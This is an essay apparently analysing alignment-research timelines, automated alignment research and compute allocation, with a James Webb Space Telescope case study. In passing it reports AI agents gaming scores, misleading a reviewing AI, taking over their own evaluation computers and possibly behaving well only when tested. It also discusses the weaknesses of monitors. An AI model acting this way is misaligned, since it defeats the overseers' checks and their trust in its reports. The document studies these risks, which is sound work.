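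When Ord wrote, surveys of experts put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. The decade he set aside for building the field is now over, and the most aggressive forecasters expect human-level AI in little more than a year. Nearsightedness is also a much weaker reason to wait, because researchers can now experiment on models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. By his reasoning, most of the effort should already have moved to direct research. But if that research includes a step that takes ten years or more and can't be sped up by working in parallel, a field that followed his advice started it too late to finish under the shorter timelines.

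### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It gave the work to a new Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to train its automated researcher with the help of other AI systems, search the researcher's behaviour and internal workings for problems, and test these methods by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the methods caught them. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious but was optimistic because some ideas had worked in early experiments and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models.

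The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

The original deadline, mid-2027, is now less than a year away. Nobody carried out the plan with the promised resources, so its history is little help in judging whether four years was a reasonable estimate. It does reveal a weakness in the formula, which counts only people. Alignment researchers who need to run experiments can also run short of computing power, so a company can lengthen the work by using that power elsewhere, even if it keeps all its researchers.

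### How much remains

In September 2026, two senior researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that alignment was still unsolved. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

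Others had become more confident over the previous year. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

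The optimists' main evidence is the behaviour of current models. Leike relies on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Models could be behaving well because they can tell they are being tested, but Leike concludes that this explains only a small part of the improvement. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training data that had made the model better at noticing tests, and the model became less aware of them and better behaved. Leike doesn't know whether his conclusion holds for other companies' models.

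Dalrymple also found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he is hopeful about methods in which weaker, trusted models supervise stronger ones. Garriga-Alonso suggests that models might be aligned because they learn from human writing, and so pick up an understanding of human values before developers try to teach them any. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he compares them to very clever twelve-year-olds, nice and somewhat naive. Elsewhere, he considers alignment solved only for models in the current paradigm, and thinks some risk remains from future systems, for example if they direct their own learning.

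Hubinger accepts much of this evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models pretty well aligned. He argues that researchers haven't yet met the conditions that were supposed to make alignment hard. People can still read what a model has done and judge it. The misaligned models researchers have found are also easy to detect, and often write out their bad intentions in their reasoning.

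Hubinger worries about training AI systems to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, such as running a business. Such training rewards gaining resources and influence. It could produce a system with goals of its own, which would then have a reason to behave well until training ended. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25 percent chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. It remains his greatest concern because developers have done little training of this kind so far but are clearly moving towards it. He has become less worried that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned system, and has cut his estimate for that from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent.

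Leike agrees that the hardest part is still to come. He says researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" while models are not yet superhuman, and that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks whose results are hard to judge. He is more hopeful than Hubinger mainly because he thinks a trustworthy automated researcher is close and could do the hardest part. Hubinger supports that plan, but expects the hard problems to appear while the research still needs a lot of human work. Some of them may also make it harder to align the automated researcher.

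The probabilities are closer together than the public statements suggest. Dalrymple puts the chance of catastrophe at up to 8 percent and Hubinger puts it somewhere above 10 percent, although Hubinger's estimate covers only the next decade and Dalrymple's assumes that alignment makes no further progress. Engineers in other fields would find either risk unacceptable.

The optimists gave their reasons before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Garriga-Alonso's confidence depends partly on progress staying smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from each failure. Faster progress can still be smooth, but it leaves less time to learn from one model before the next arrives. Leike had warned in January that this might happen.

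*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 researcher-years into AI safety since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000, using a broader definition than McAleese's. It also estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that the Apollo programme, including the rocketry that led up to it, took about 3.5 million. The essay places alignment between the two and guesses that it is about 10 percent done, or perhaps 20 percent if AI can take over the more routine work. Most of the person-year figures come from chatbots, and the essay describes the percentages as a gut feeling.

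Still, they allow a rough calculation of when alignment would be finished. If the field keeps growing by 20 percent a year, as the essay assumes, the total work done also grows by 20 percent a year. Alignment would then be finished around 2035 if it was 20 percent done in March 2026, when the essay appeared, and around 2038 if it was 10 percent done. If growth rose immediately to 50 percent a year, the dates would be about 2031 and 2033. The calculation assumes that all the work can be done in parallel, so a long serial step could make every date later, while research by AI systems could make them earlier. The AI Futures Project expects the Superhuman AI Researcher four years before the earliest of these dates, and the expert panel's median for AGI is twelve years after the latest.

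## How AI research labour changes what each month is worth

Calendar years, the usual measure of the time left for alignment research, become a poor measure once AI systems do much of the research, because a month of work by many capable AI researchers could achieve more than a year of work by today's field. A better measure is total research output over the whole period, which grows with both the number of AI workers and their skill. That skill can grow quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, on a benchmark that gave AI systems the code and data behind a published paper, they could reproduce the paper's results about 20 percent of the time. Fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark.

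### Weighting months by output

Suppose monthly output doubles every four months, and call the output of the first four months one unit.

| Months | Output | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 3 |
| 9–12 | 4 | 7 |
| 13–16 | 8 | 15 |
| 17–20 | 16 | 31 |
| 21–24 | 32 | 63 |
| 25–28 | 64 | 127 |

The last four months of the two years yield 32 of the 63 units, just over half. The next four months yield 64, one more than the whole two years. The first year yields only 7 units, which the third year's workers could produce in under three weeks.

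The value of extra months depends heavily on the growth rate. If output doubled every eight months, the last four months would yield a third of the two-year total, and four further months would add 47 percent to that total. Halting capability research at month 24 would freeze the number and skill of the AI workers, so the next four months would yield about 44 units instead of 64.

All of this assumes that the AI workers produce good alignment research. For that, somebody has to be able to check the work, developers have to assign computing power to safety, and the AI workers have to be trustworthy.

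### What automated alignment researchers can do

The most direct test so far is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, train bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. Each team worked on one of ten failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
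- complying with jailbreaks, which are tricks for extracting harmful answers
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. A monitoring AI rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

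The score on each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the training had closed. A model that improved from 60 to 80 percent would score 0.5. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one score is very low. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

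For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains mostly held in automated audits of up to five conversation turns and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

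Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas as the agents could. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have come up with better ideas. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

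The study also includes an early trial of one model aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score probably overstates how well the model was aligned in general. Still, AI labour can evidently replace a good deal of human labour on failures that people have already defined and can measure.

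### The same labour speeds up capability research

AI companies are using far more of this labour to make their models more capable. Anthropic's automation index sorts the company's AI research and development by how much of the work Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

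In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that the staff worked.

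Hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People can also become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now holds Anthropic back, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Under this law, when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the whole. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would be only five times faster.

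In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and coarse questions, and the report itself for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR's October estimate of a twofold speed-up is better evidence, but it is too recent to show whether that pace will last. It also suggests that a great deal of AI labour can produce a fairly modest speed-up, since Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. By comparison, output that doubled every four months would grow eightfold in a year.

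Any speed-up in capability research also brings forward the date by which alignment has to be ready. Suppose dangerous AI arrives after a fixed amount of capability research, and AI labour speeds up safety and capability research equally. The amount of safety research done by then depends only on how developers divide their effort. If 6 percent goes to safety, they do 6 units of safety research for every 94 of capability research, whether this takes two years or ten. Doubling the speed of both would not increase the amount of safety research done by the deadline, but raising safety's share to 12 percent would slightly more than double it.

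Those percentages are close to real ones. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 percent of the portion used for research done by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If the gap between the two figures persists, safety's share should rise as AI does more of the research.

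AI labour will probably speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark and quickly see whether it improved, and AI agents do best with that kind of feedback. Alignment research also includes work that still runs at human speed, such as deciding whether a system is safe enough to use, and faster progress leaves less time for it. OpenAI warns that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

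Developers can change the ratio by moving AI workers from capability research to safety. In the doubling example, a 6 percent share yields 3.8 units of safety research in two years. If the developer then put every AI worker on safety for four months, they would produce about 44 units, nearly twelve times the total from those two years, even if the workers didn't improve further. Keeping the 6 percent share would yield less than 3 units in the same four months.

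Restricting capability research doesn't by itself move workers to safety research. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. The think tank IFP therefore proposes incentives to steer computing power and staff towards safety research or serving customers once automated AI research passes a risk threshold.

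### Whether late AI labour can replace early human work

Human alignment research done now may still matter, even if the first year yields 7 units and the seventh four-month period yields 64. The table treats all units of research as interchangeable, which they aren't in practice. AI workers might produce a huge amount of work that nobody can check, or be unable to do the part that matters most.

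Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI worker is sabotaging it. They describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next is safe. Somebody has to combine all the research into one estimate of the chance that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. This involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't safely test a powerful AI where it could do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much weight to give the results.

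Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests' blind spots are unrelated, it passes all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If the tests all share the same blind spot, it passes all five 20 percent of the time. AI workers with the same weights and training data are more likely than people to share blind spots. Training on human feedback also rewards research that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

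A limit on how much research people can check considerably changes what each month is worth. If people can check only 4 units of research in any four months, the two-year total of usable research falls from 63 units to 19. The first year then contributes more than a third of the total, and four months beyond the two years add only 4 units.

Defenders of automation can reply that human alignment research also contains undetected errors, which Bowkis and colleagues accept, and that AI workers can help with checking. Scalable oversight methods, which are still being developed, break a hard judgement into parts people can assess, and they could raise the limit a long way. However, existing methods don't have a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share flaws, and an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI whose work it checks. Until that changes, the output people can rely on will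 probably grow more slowly than total output.

Another objection is that faster-thinking AI workers could shorten Soares's serial steps, even though extra workers wouldn't. A step might take three years, including nine months of waiting for experiments. Workers who thought ten times as fast would finish the other 27 months of work in under three months, and the whole step in about a year. AI's recent progress in mathematics is a reason to believe it could do such work at all. In lectures this autumn, Christiano said he expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics.

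This is a strong reply, but mathematicians can check a proof, and alignment researchers have no comparable check on whether a new way of thinking about alignment is the right one. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study mostly improved on known approaches. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique. When the researchers accepted only ideas that an AI judge rated as novel, the agents produced more original methods that did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

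The time spent waiting for experiments may also grow. Some failures may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, and agents can't try hundreds of ideas if each test takes that long. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. AI workers may soon be able to redo early human work on known failures for a few dollars an hour. Early work on basic concepts, and on finding failures that nobody can measure yet, should keep more of its value.

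The remaining danger is that the AI workers are themselves misaligned. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, though the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation.

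Relying on each generation of AI to check that the next is trustworthy adds to the problem. If each check independently has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that five in a row are all correct is only 77 percent.

Supporters of automated research answer that developers don't have to trust a worker whose results they can verify independently. Chen and colleagues kept the hidden benchmark out of the agents' reach and used a separate program for scoring. Anthropic screens every action its agents take on its main internal platform, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. These precautions make automated research on measurable failures reasonably safe. They help much less with research whose quality nobody can score, where a misaligned worker could do the most damage. The precautions also depend heavily on other AI systems. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags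 about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them.

### How much computing power safety research should get

AI workers need chips, which capability researchers and customers also want. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a regulator might divide one company's supply. At what the paper calls full speed, half goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The company then gets from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of its AI along the way. That probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate of the real risk. Gan also tries the model with a 25 percent chance of losing control.

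The hazard in the model is:

hazard = (risk from current capability + risk from gaining capability) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard from then on. Slowing capability research gives S more time to grow before each new level of capability, but it also keeps the company exposed to the hazard at each level for longer.

Safety research has steeply diminishing returns in this model. Learning continues at half its normal rate with no computing power dedicated to safety, and the other half of the rate grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Raising that share from 5 to 20 percent makes learning 1.5 times as fast, and raising it to 70 percent, the most Gan allows, makes it 2.4 times as fast. If this is realistic, moving every AI worker to safety would gain far less than the doubling example suggests.

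In Gan's model, the regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe without costing customers more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff or delaying any capability by more than 12 months. Taking a constant share from customers raises safety's share to about 15 percent and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Taking more at the start and less later cuts it to 51 percent, and the best plan Gan tested that could also slow capability research cuts it to 50 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent to begin with, taking more from customers early cuts it to 14 percent. The model assumes all safety knowledge is correct, so undetected errors would make these gains smaller.

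If customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff, they lose a lot when the takeoff is delayed, so taking the extra computing power for safety from them now does less harm. Otherwise, it is better to take it from capability research. The case for taking it from capability research is also stronger when that research has more than 64 percent of the chips, because losing a few then causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes free users and internal use, but if most of it is capability research, then under Gan's rule the extra computing power for safety should come from there.

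Gan gives two reasons for spending early on safety. Early safety knowledge reduces all the later hazard, and customers lose less at the start, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. But the baseline also assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff and doesn't make safety research any more productive. Gan calculates that safety productivity would have to rise at least 3.2-fold over the takeoff before it could make sense to increase safety's share relative to customers' over time. Output that doubled every four months would rise about 23-fold in 18 months. If AI workers improved safety research that quickly, it could be better to save some of the safety budget until they were more skilled. The case for spending early would stand, though, if they mainly produced work that people couldn't check.

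## How the James Webb Space Telescope programme used its extra years

The James Webb Space Telescope is the kind of project Yudkowsky had in mind when he compared aligned AI to space probes that nobody can repair after launch. NASA, working with the European and Canadian space agencies, launched it fourteen years later than first planned and at about twenty times the first cost estimate. The telescope has since performed better than its designers required. The programme used some of the extra years to make the telescope more reliable, but lost others to budget shortages and avoidable mistakes.

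### Launch dates and costs

Astronomers discussed a successor to the Hubble Space Telescope at a workshop in September 1989, the year before Hubble launched. In 1996 a committee recommended an infrared telescope. The estimated cost was then $500 million, according to the American Ceramic Society, and the first planned launch date was 2007.

By 2008 the cost estimate had reached about $5 billion, and NASA's managers believed they had a 70 percent chance of launching in June 2014. An outside review in 2010 concluded that they had no chance of meeting that date (Thomas 2022, *Webb Telescope Completes 30-Day Journey More Than 30 Years in the Making*). The project had routinely put off work to stay within each year's budget, which made the work take longer and cost more in total. In 2011 the House of Representatives' spending committee tried to cancel the telescope. The Senate saved it, and it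 continued with new senior managers and a legal cap on development costs.

Work then went fairly smoothly until engineers began assembling and testing the spacecraft. Between September 2017 and June 2018, NASA delayed the launch three times. In its letter announcing the third delay, NASA (2018) put the total cost at $9.66 billion. The pandemic then pushed the launch to October 2021, and it later slipped to December.

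| Date of estimate | Planned launch | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2007 | $0.5 billion |
| 2008 | June 2014 | $5 billion |
| 2011 | October 2018 | $8.8 billion |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | $9.66 billion |
| Outcome | 25 December 2021 | about $10 billion |

The 1996 figure predates any detailed design. The 2011 figure of $8.8 billion covers the telescope's whole life, while NASA's 2018 estimate, also $8.8 billion, covers development alone.

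### Why it had to work without repair

Astronauts could visit Hubble and repair it, but Webb operates 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, about four times as far as the Moon. Its designers did not plan for it to be serviced.

The telescope also had to unfold in flight. Its mirror is about 6.5 metres across and has to stay below 55 kelvin (about −218 °C), because a warm telescope would give off infrared light of its own. A five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court keeps it cold. No available rocket had a nose cone much wider than 5 metres, so engineers folded both the mirror and the sunshield for launch.

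*Lessons learned from systems engineering on the James Webb Space Telescope* (Menzel, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) counts 344 single-point failures, meaning parts or steps whose failure alone could end the mission. Of these, 295 were involved in unfolding the telescope. Menzel, the lead systems engineer, told reporters that it was hard to give a release mechanism a full backup, according to SpaceNews. The telescope had 178 release devices, 107 of which held down the sunshield's membranes.

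Even very reliable devices add up to a considerable risk when there are 178 of them. *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022) estimated, on conservative assumptions, that each device had a 99.94 to 99.96 percent chance of working. If failures were independent and any one would end the mission, the chance that all 178 worked was only 90 to 93 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would have required devices that failed about once in 18,000 uses.

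Most of the 344 possible single-point failures could have occurred in roughly the first two weeks after launch. The project manager, Bill Ochs, described those weeks as the most anxious of the mission (Shapiro, 2022, *The James Webb telescope had 344 ‘single point failures’ before launch*). The telescope completed its last major deployment on 8 January 2022.

### How engineers dealt with a single-point failure

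Engineers began with a failure modes and effects analysis, listing the ways each part could fail and working out what each failure would do to the mission. If a single failure could end the mission and they could not add a backup, they wrote a control plan for the part, which set out the design measures, inspections and tests that would make the failure unlikely. The project originally had 37 of these plans.

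In February 2019, reliability engineers began expanding the plans, drawing on lessons from the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents. The new versions paid more attention to common causes of failure, where one mistake, such as a badly written assembly instruction, could disable many devices at once. Common causes undermine the assumption in the calculation above that devices fail independently.

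The engineers also sorted critical steps by how closely NASA had to supervise them. For routine steps, NASA reviewed the data afterwards. For more important ones, a NASA specialist watched the work but could sign off on it later. At the strictest level, the contractor could not close up an area until NASA had inspected the work and signed off on it.

The release devices needed this supervision because each could be fired only once, so engineers could test many copies but not the ones that would fly. Each device held a rod in place with tightly wound wire, secured by two fuse wires. Firing either fuse was supposed to let the wire unwind and free the rod.

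In October 2019, one of the sunshield's 107 devices failed to release when engineers fired only its backup circuit. They investigated even though the device released on its primary circuit and both circuits would fire in flight. They found several previously unknown failure modes in a type of device that had already flown on other missions. Many came from how the two fuse wires reacted.

The engineers changed the fuse arrangement and the assembly instructions. After a similar study of the larger devices that held the telescope to the spacecraft, they switched from hand winding to machine winding. Kalia and colleagues also found that the supplier had calculated its reliability figure without data from tests or earlier flights. Their estimate of the chance that a device would fire was significantly lower than the supplier's. Before launch, specialists in French Guiana checked about 600 more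 inspection points.

### Testing a telescope that was too big to test whole

No vacuum chamber could hold the unfolded telescope, so engineers tested it in pieces. They kept the mirrors and instruments in a chamber in Houston for about 100 days, at the temperatures expected in space. They tested the spacecraft and folded sunshield separately in California, and used a one-third-scale sunshield to study how well the full-size one would block heat.

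The engineers used these results to correct computer models of each piece, then combined the models to predict how the whole telescope would behave. The complete, unfolded observatory was not exposed to vacuum until it was in flight (Thomson, 2023). NASA had two independent models of the telescope's temperature to guard against a mistake in the predictions.

Engineers could do some tests on the real hardware. They shook the assembled observatory to simulate launch and unfolded it on the ground. They used a crane and counterweights to offset gravity when unfolding the telescope, according to McElwain (2020).

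The engineers had already practised on a full-size copy of the sunshield, but the first deployment of the real one, in November 2017, revealed a fault the practice had missed. A clip released a cable too late, and the slack looped around a neighbouring mechanism and snagged. Menzel and colleagues say the same snag in space would have been a severe failure. The engineers added guards, resized the clips and checked the routing of all the other tensioning cables.

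Another danger came from the rocket. In late 2016, data from other launches suggested that more air than expected remained in the nose cone when it opened. The sudden drop in pressure could make the folded sunshield billow and damage the pins holding it down. Arianespace, which operated the rocket, flew pressure sensors on earlier missions and modified its vents, while the telescope's engineers tested how much force the sunshield could take. This took about two years and used data from five earlier flights, which extra engineers could have done little to speed up.

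### What outside reviewers changed

NASA brought in outside reviewers early for the parts it considered hardest. Hubble had gone into space with a misshapen mirror, so a group of independent optics experts followed Webb's optics from the design stage. In January 2007 a separate review checked whether prototypes of ten new technologies worked in realistic conditions. Menzel and colleagues credit this early scrutiny with preventing technological problems in the flight telescope.

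The project was already in trouble when the reviews of the whole of it came. In February 2018 the US Government Accountability Office warned that NASA was unlikely to meet its 2019 launch date, as Physics World reports. NASA then appointed a ten-member board under Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive, which spent two months reviewing everything that could affect the mission's success.

The board recommended putting one experienced engineer in charge of everything from deployment to the first scientific observations, as NASA does for Mars landings. It asked for an audit to look for "embedded problems", meaning undetected faults already built into the telescope. It also wanted the engineers who designed each part to remain responsible for it until it was working in space. NASA accepted the intent of all the recommendations and moved the launch to March 2021.

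### Who coordinated the work, and who could delay it

About 20,000 people worked on the telescope over almost two decades. Northrop Grumman was the main contractor, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center managed development, and other companies, universities and space agencies supplied parts. More than 20 permanent working groups brought together specialists from different teams to solve problems that involved more than one team.

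A central systems engineering team had final approval over most technical choices. This stopped other teams from improving their own part in ways that made the whole telescope worse. For example, the team that handled pointing could have met its weight limit by removing one of the wheels that turn the telescope, but the central team judged it too dangerous to lose a backup.

Coordination sometimes failed, as when the teams designing the main camera and the telescope began with different assumptions about the optics. The telescope team changed its design to match the camera, which opened a path for stray light. Engineers blocked most of that light, but astronomers still have to avoid pointing the telescope where certain bright stars would spoil the image.

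Several groups had authority to delay the launch. Technicians could stop work they thought was unsafe, and Northrop Grumman rewarded people who did. NASA's senior management council approved the launch date and budget, and Congress controlled the money. The European Space Agency was accountable for the rocket, but NASA had a formal vote at the final readiness reviews. Once the telescope was in space, a board led by the project manager decided how to proceed when something went wrong.

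These arrangements worked less well than they sound. Young's board found that people disagreed about who reported to whom, and that summaries for senior managers could make problems look less serious than they were. Seventy percent of the scheduled work assumed six- or seven-day weeks, and the schedule had no spare time before the telescope was due to ship. Workers may be reluctant to use their right to stop work if they believe it will delay the whole project.

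The schedule was more flexible after launch because the telescope could remain stable for long periods between steps of the sunshield's deployment. When sensors did not confirm that the sunshield's protective covers had opened, engineers compared the data with a test on the full-size copy and concluded that the covers were open.

### Separating useful time from lost time

The clearest losses came from three mistakes during assembly and testing:

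- Workers cleaned propulsion valves with a solvent that damaged them, because nobody had checked with the manufacturer.
- A technician wired a test incorrectly and sent excess voltage into pressure sensors. The inspector took the technician's word that the wiring was right.
- Workers left the nuts on the sunshield's covers too loose, and bolts came off during a test that exposed the spacecraft to the noise of a launch.

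Human errors delayed the programme by 18 months and added $600 million to its cost, according to Kalia and colleagues. Both figures are more than half of the totals given by Young's board, which recommended a 29-month delay and estimated that it would cost about $1 billion.

However, the loose bolts are hard to classify. Workers had tightened the nuts only until they were level with the ends of the bolts, to keep the fasteners from snagging the sunshield, and this stopped the locking mechanism from working. The precaution had created a new fault, which a test then caught. The mistakes also led the board to request a search for other hidden faults, so some of the time spent recovering from them probably improved reliability.

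In testimony to Congress, Young (2018) gave four other causes of the delay: embedded problems, lack of experience with parts such as the sunshield, the system's complexity and "excessive optimism". Optimism mostly explains why NASA missed its dates, since an unrealistic schedule can create more work only indirectly, if managers postpone difficult tasks or workers rush. Even the March 2021 launch date carried a 20 percent chance of further delay, as The Space Review reports, and made no allowance for new errors that would take months to fix. Four electronics boxes failed in 2019 and 2021.

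Lack of experience also explains much of the earlier delay. Northrop Grumman's engineers later called it "the problem of newness". When they set the telescope's requirements in 2004, their temperature model had about 7 percent of its eventual detail. As they added detail, they discovered more requirements. Teams complained that the central engineers kept changing the requirements, but the engineers concluded afterwards that they had been filling in what was missing.

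After a major design review in 2010, new estimates showed that one instrument might not stay cold enough. Engineers had to add radiators, including one that unfolded in space. Without this work the telescope might not have met its requirements, though on the schedule it looked like a delay. A more careful team might have found the problem sooner, but it would still have needed to do the same work.

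Budget shortages delayed the discovery of design problems and made them more expensive to fix. NASA postponed the spacecraft's detailed design while work on the telescope continued. Engineers found only afterwards that vibrations from a refrigeration compressor could travel through the spacecraft and blur the images. Changing the hardware was by then very undesirable, so they planned to adjust the compressor's speed in orbit, which was possible only because the refrigerator had spare cooling power.

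People can also make good use of an unplanned delay, as the telescope's engineers did during the pandemic. While much of the team worked remotely, engineers reviewed documents, rehearsed their response to failures and improved a simulator of the telescope's pointing system. They used the simulator to find timing faults in the software, which they corrected before launch.

### How much one success proves

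Webb completed all 50 major deployments, and its optics perform about twice as well as NASA required. Its software put it into safe mode six times, and a micrometeoroid did more damage to one mirror segment than engineers had expected from any single impact in five years. But the telescope had enough margin to keep meeting its requirements.

The case shows that a first attempt at something new can succeed after long preparation, even when nobody can test the complete system beforehand. It is much weaker evidence of how likely success was. Suppose someone thinks this kind of preparation is equally likely to have a success rate of 95 percent or 60 percent. After one success, they should give the higher rate a probability of only 61 percent. Aerospace America points out that NASA had no earlier space telescopes of similar design to base its risk estimates on, and one flight adds little evidence.

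We also can't tell from one flight which precautions were necessary. Kalia and colleagues give much of the credit to the expanded control plans, but nobody knows whether the telescope would have worked with the original ones. The faults that engineers found and fixed are better evidence for the value of preparation than the telescope's success. If they had skipped the 2017 deployment test to save time, they might have launched a sunshield whose cables could still snag.

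## Whether more time would let alignment research be run like the telescope programme

The telescope's engineers listed the ways it could fail, tested each part, let outside reviewers inspect their work and postponed the launch when they found problems. With enough years, AI developers could perhaps do the same and switch on a superintelligence only when they had good reason to trust it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a similar argument in a 2021 tweet, saying that the field would succeed if it adopted the safety practices common in other branches of engineering. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the tweet in his essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues more directly for patience, on the grounds that engineers can build a safe bridge without a hundred practice bridges if their blueprints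 are good enough. AGI would need much more preparation than a bridge, but the main worry in the essay is that somebody will build it before the blueprints are ready.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that people do sometimes get complex technology right the first time, as with the moon landing. They usually do it by first working in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to teach them what they need.

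Webb is a good test case for this hope because its engineers had advantages that AI developers may lack. The table compares Webb with AI development on seven of these advantages.

| Condition | Webb | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Established theories of heat, light and mechanics | No theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its internal workings |
| Fixed specification | Stated limits for temperature, weight and image quality | Open-ended work that nobody can describe in advance |
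| Tests that resemble use | Cold vacuum tests of each major piece | Tests in which the AI can't do irreversible harm |
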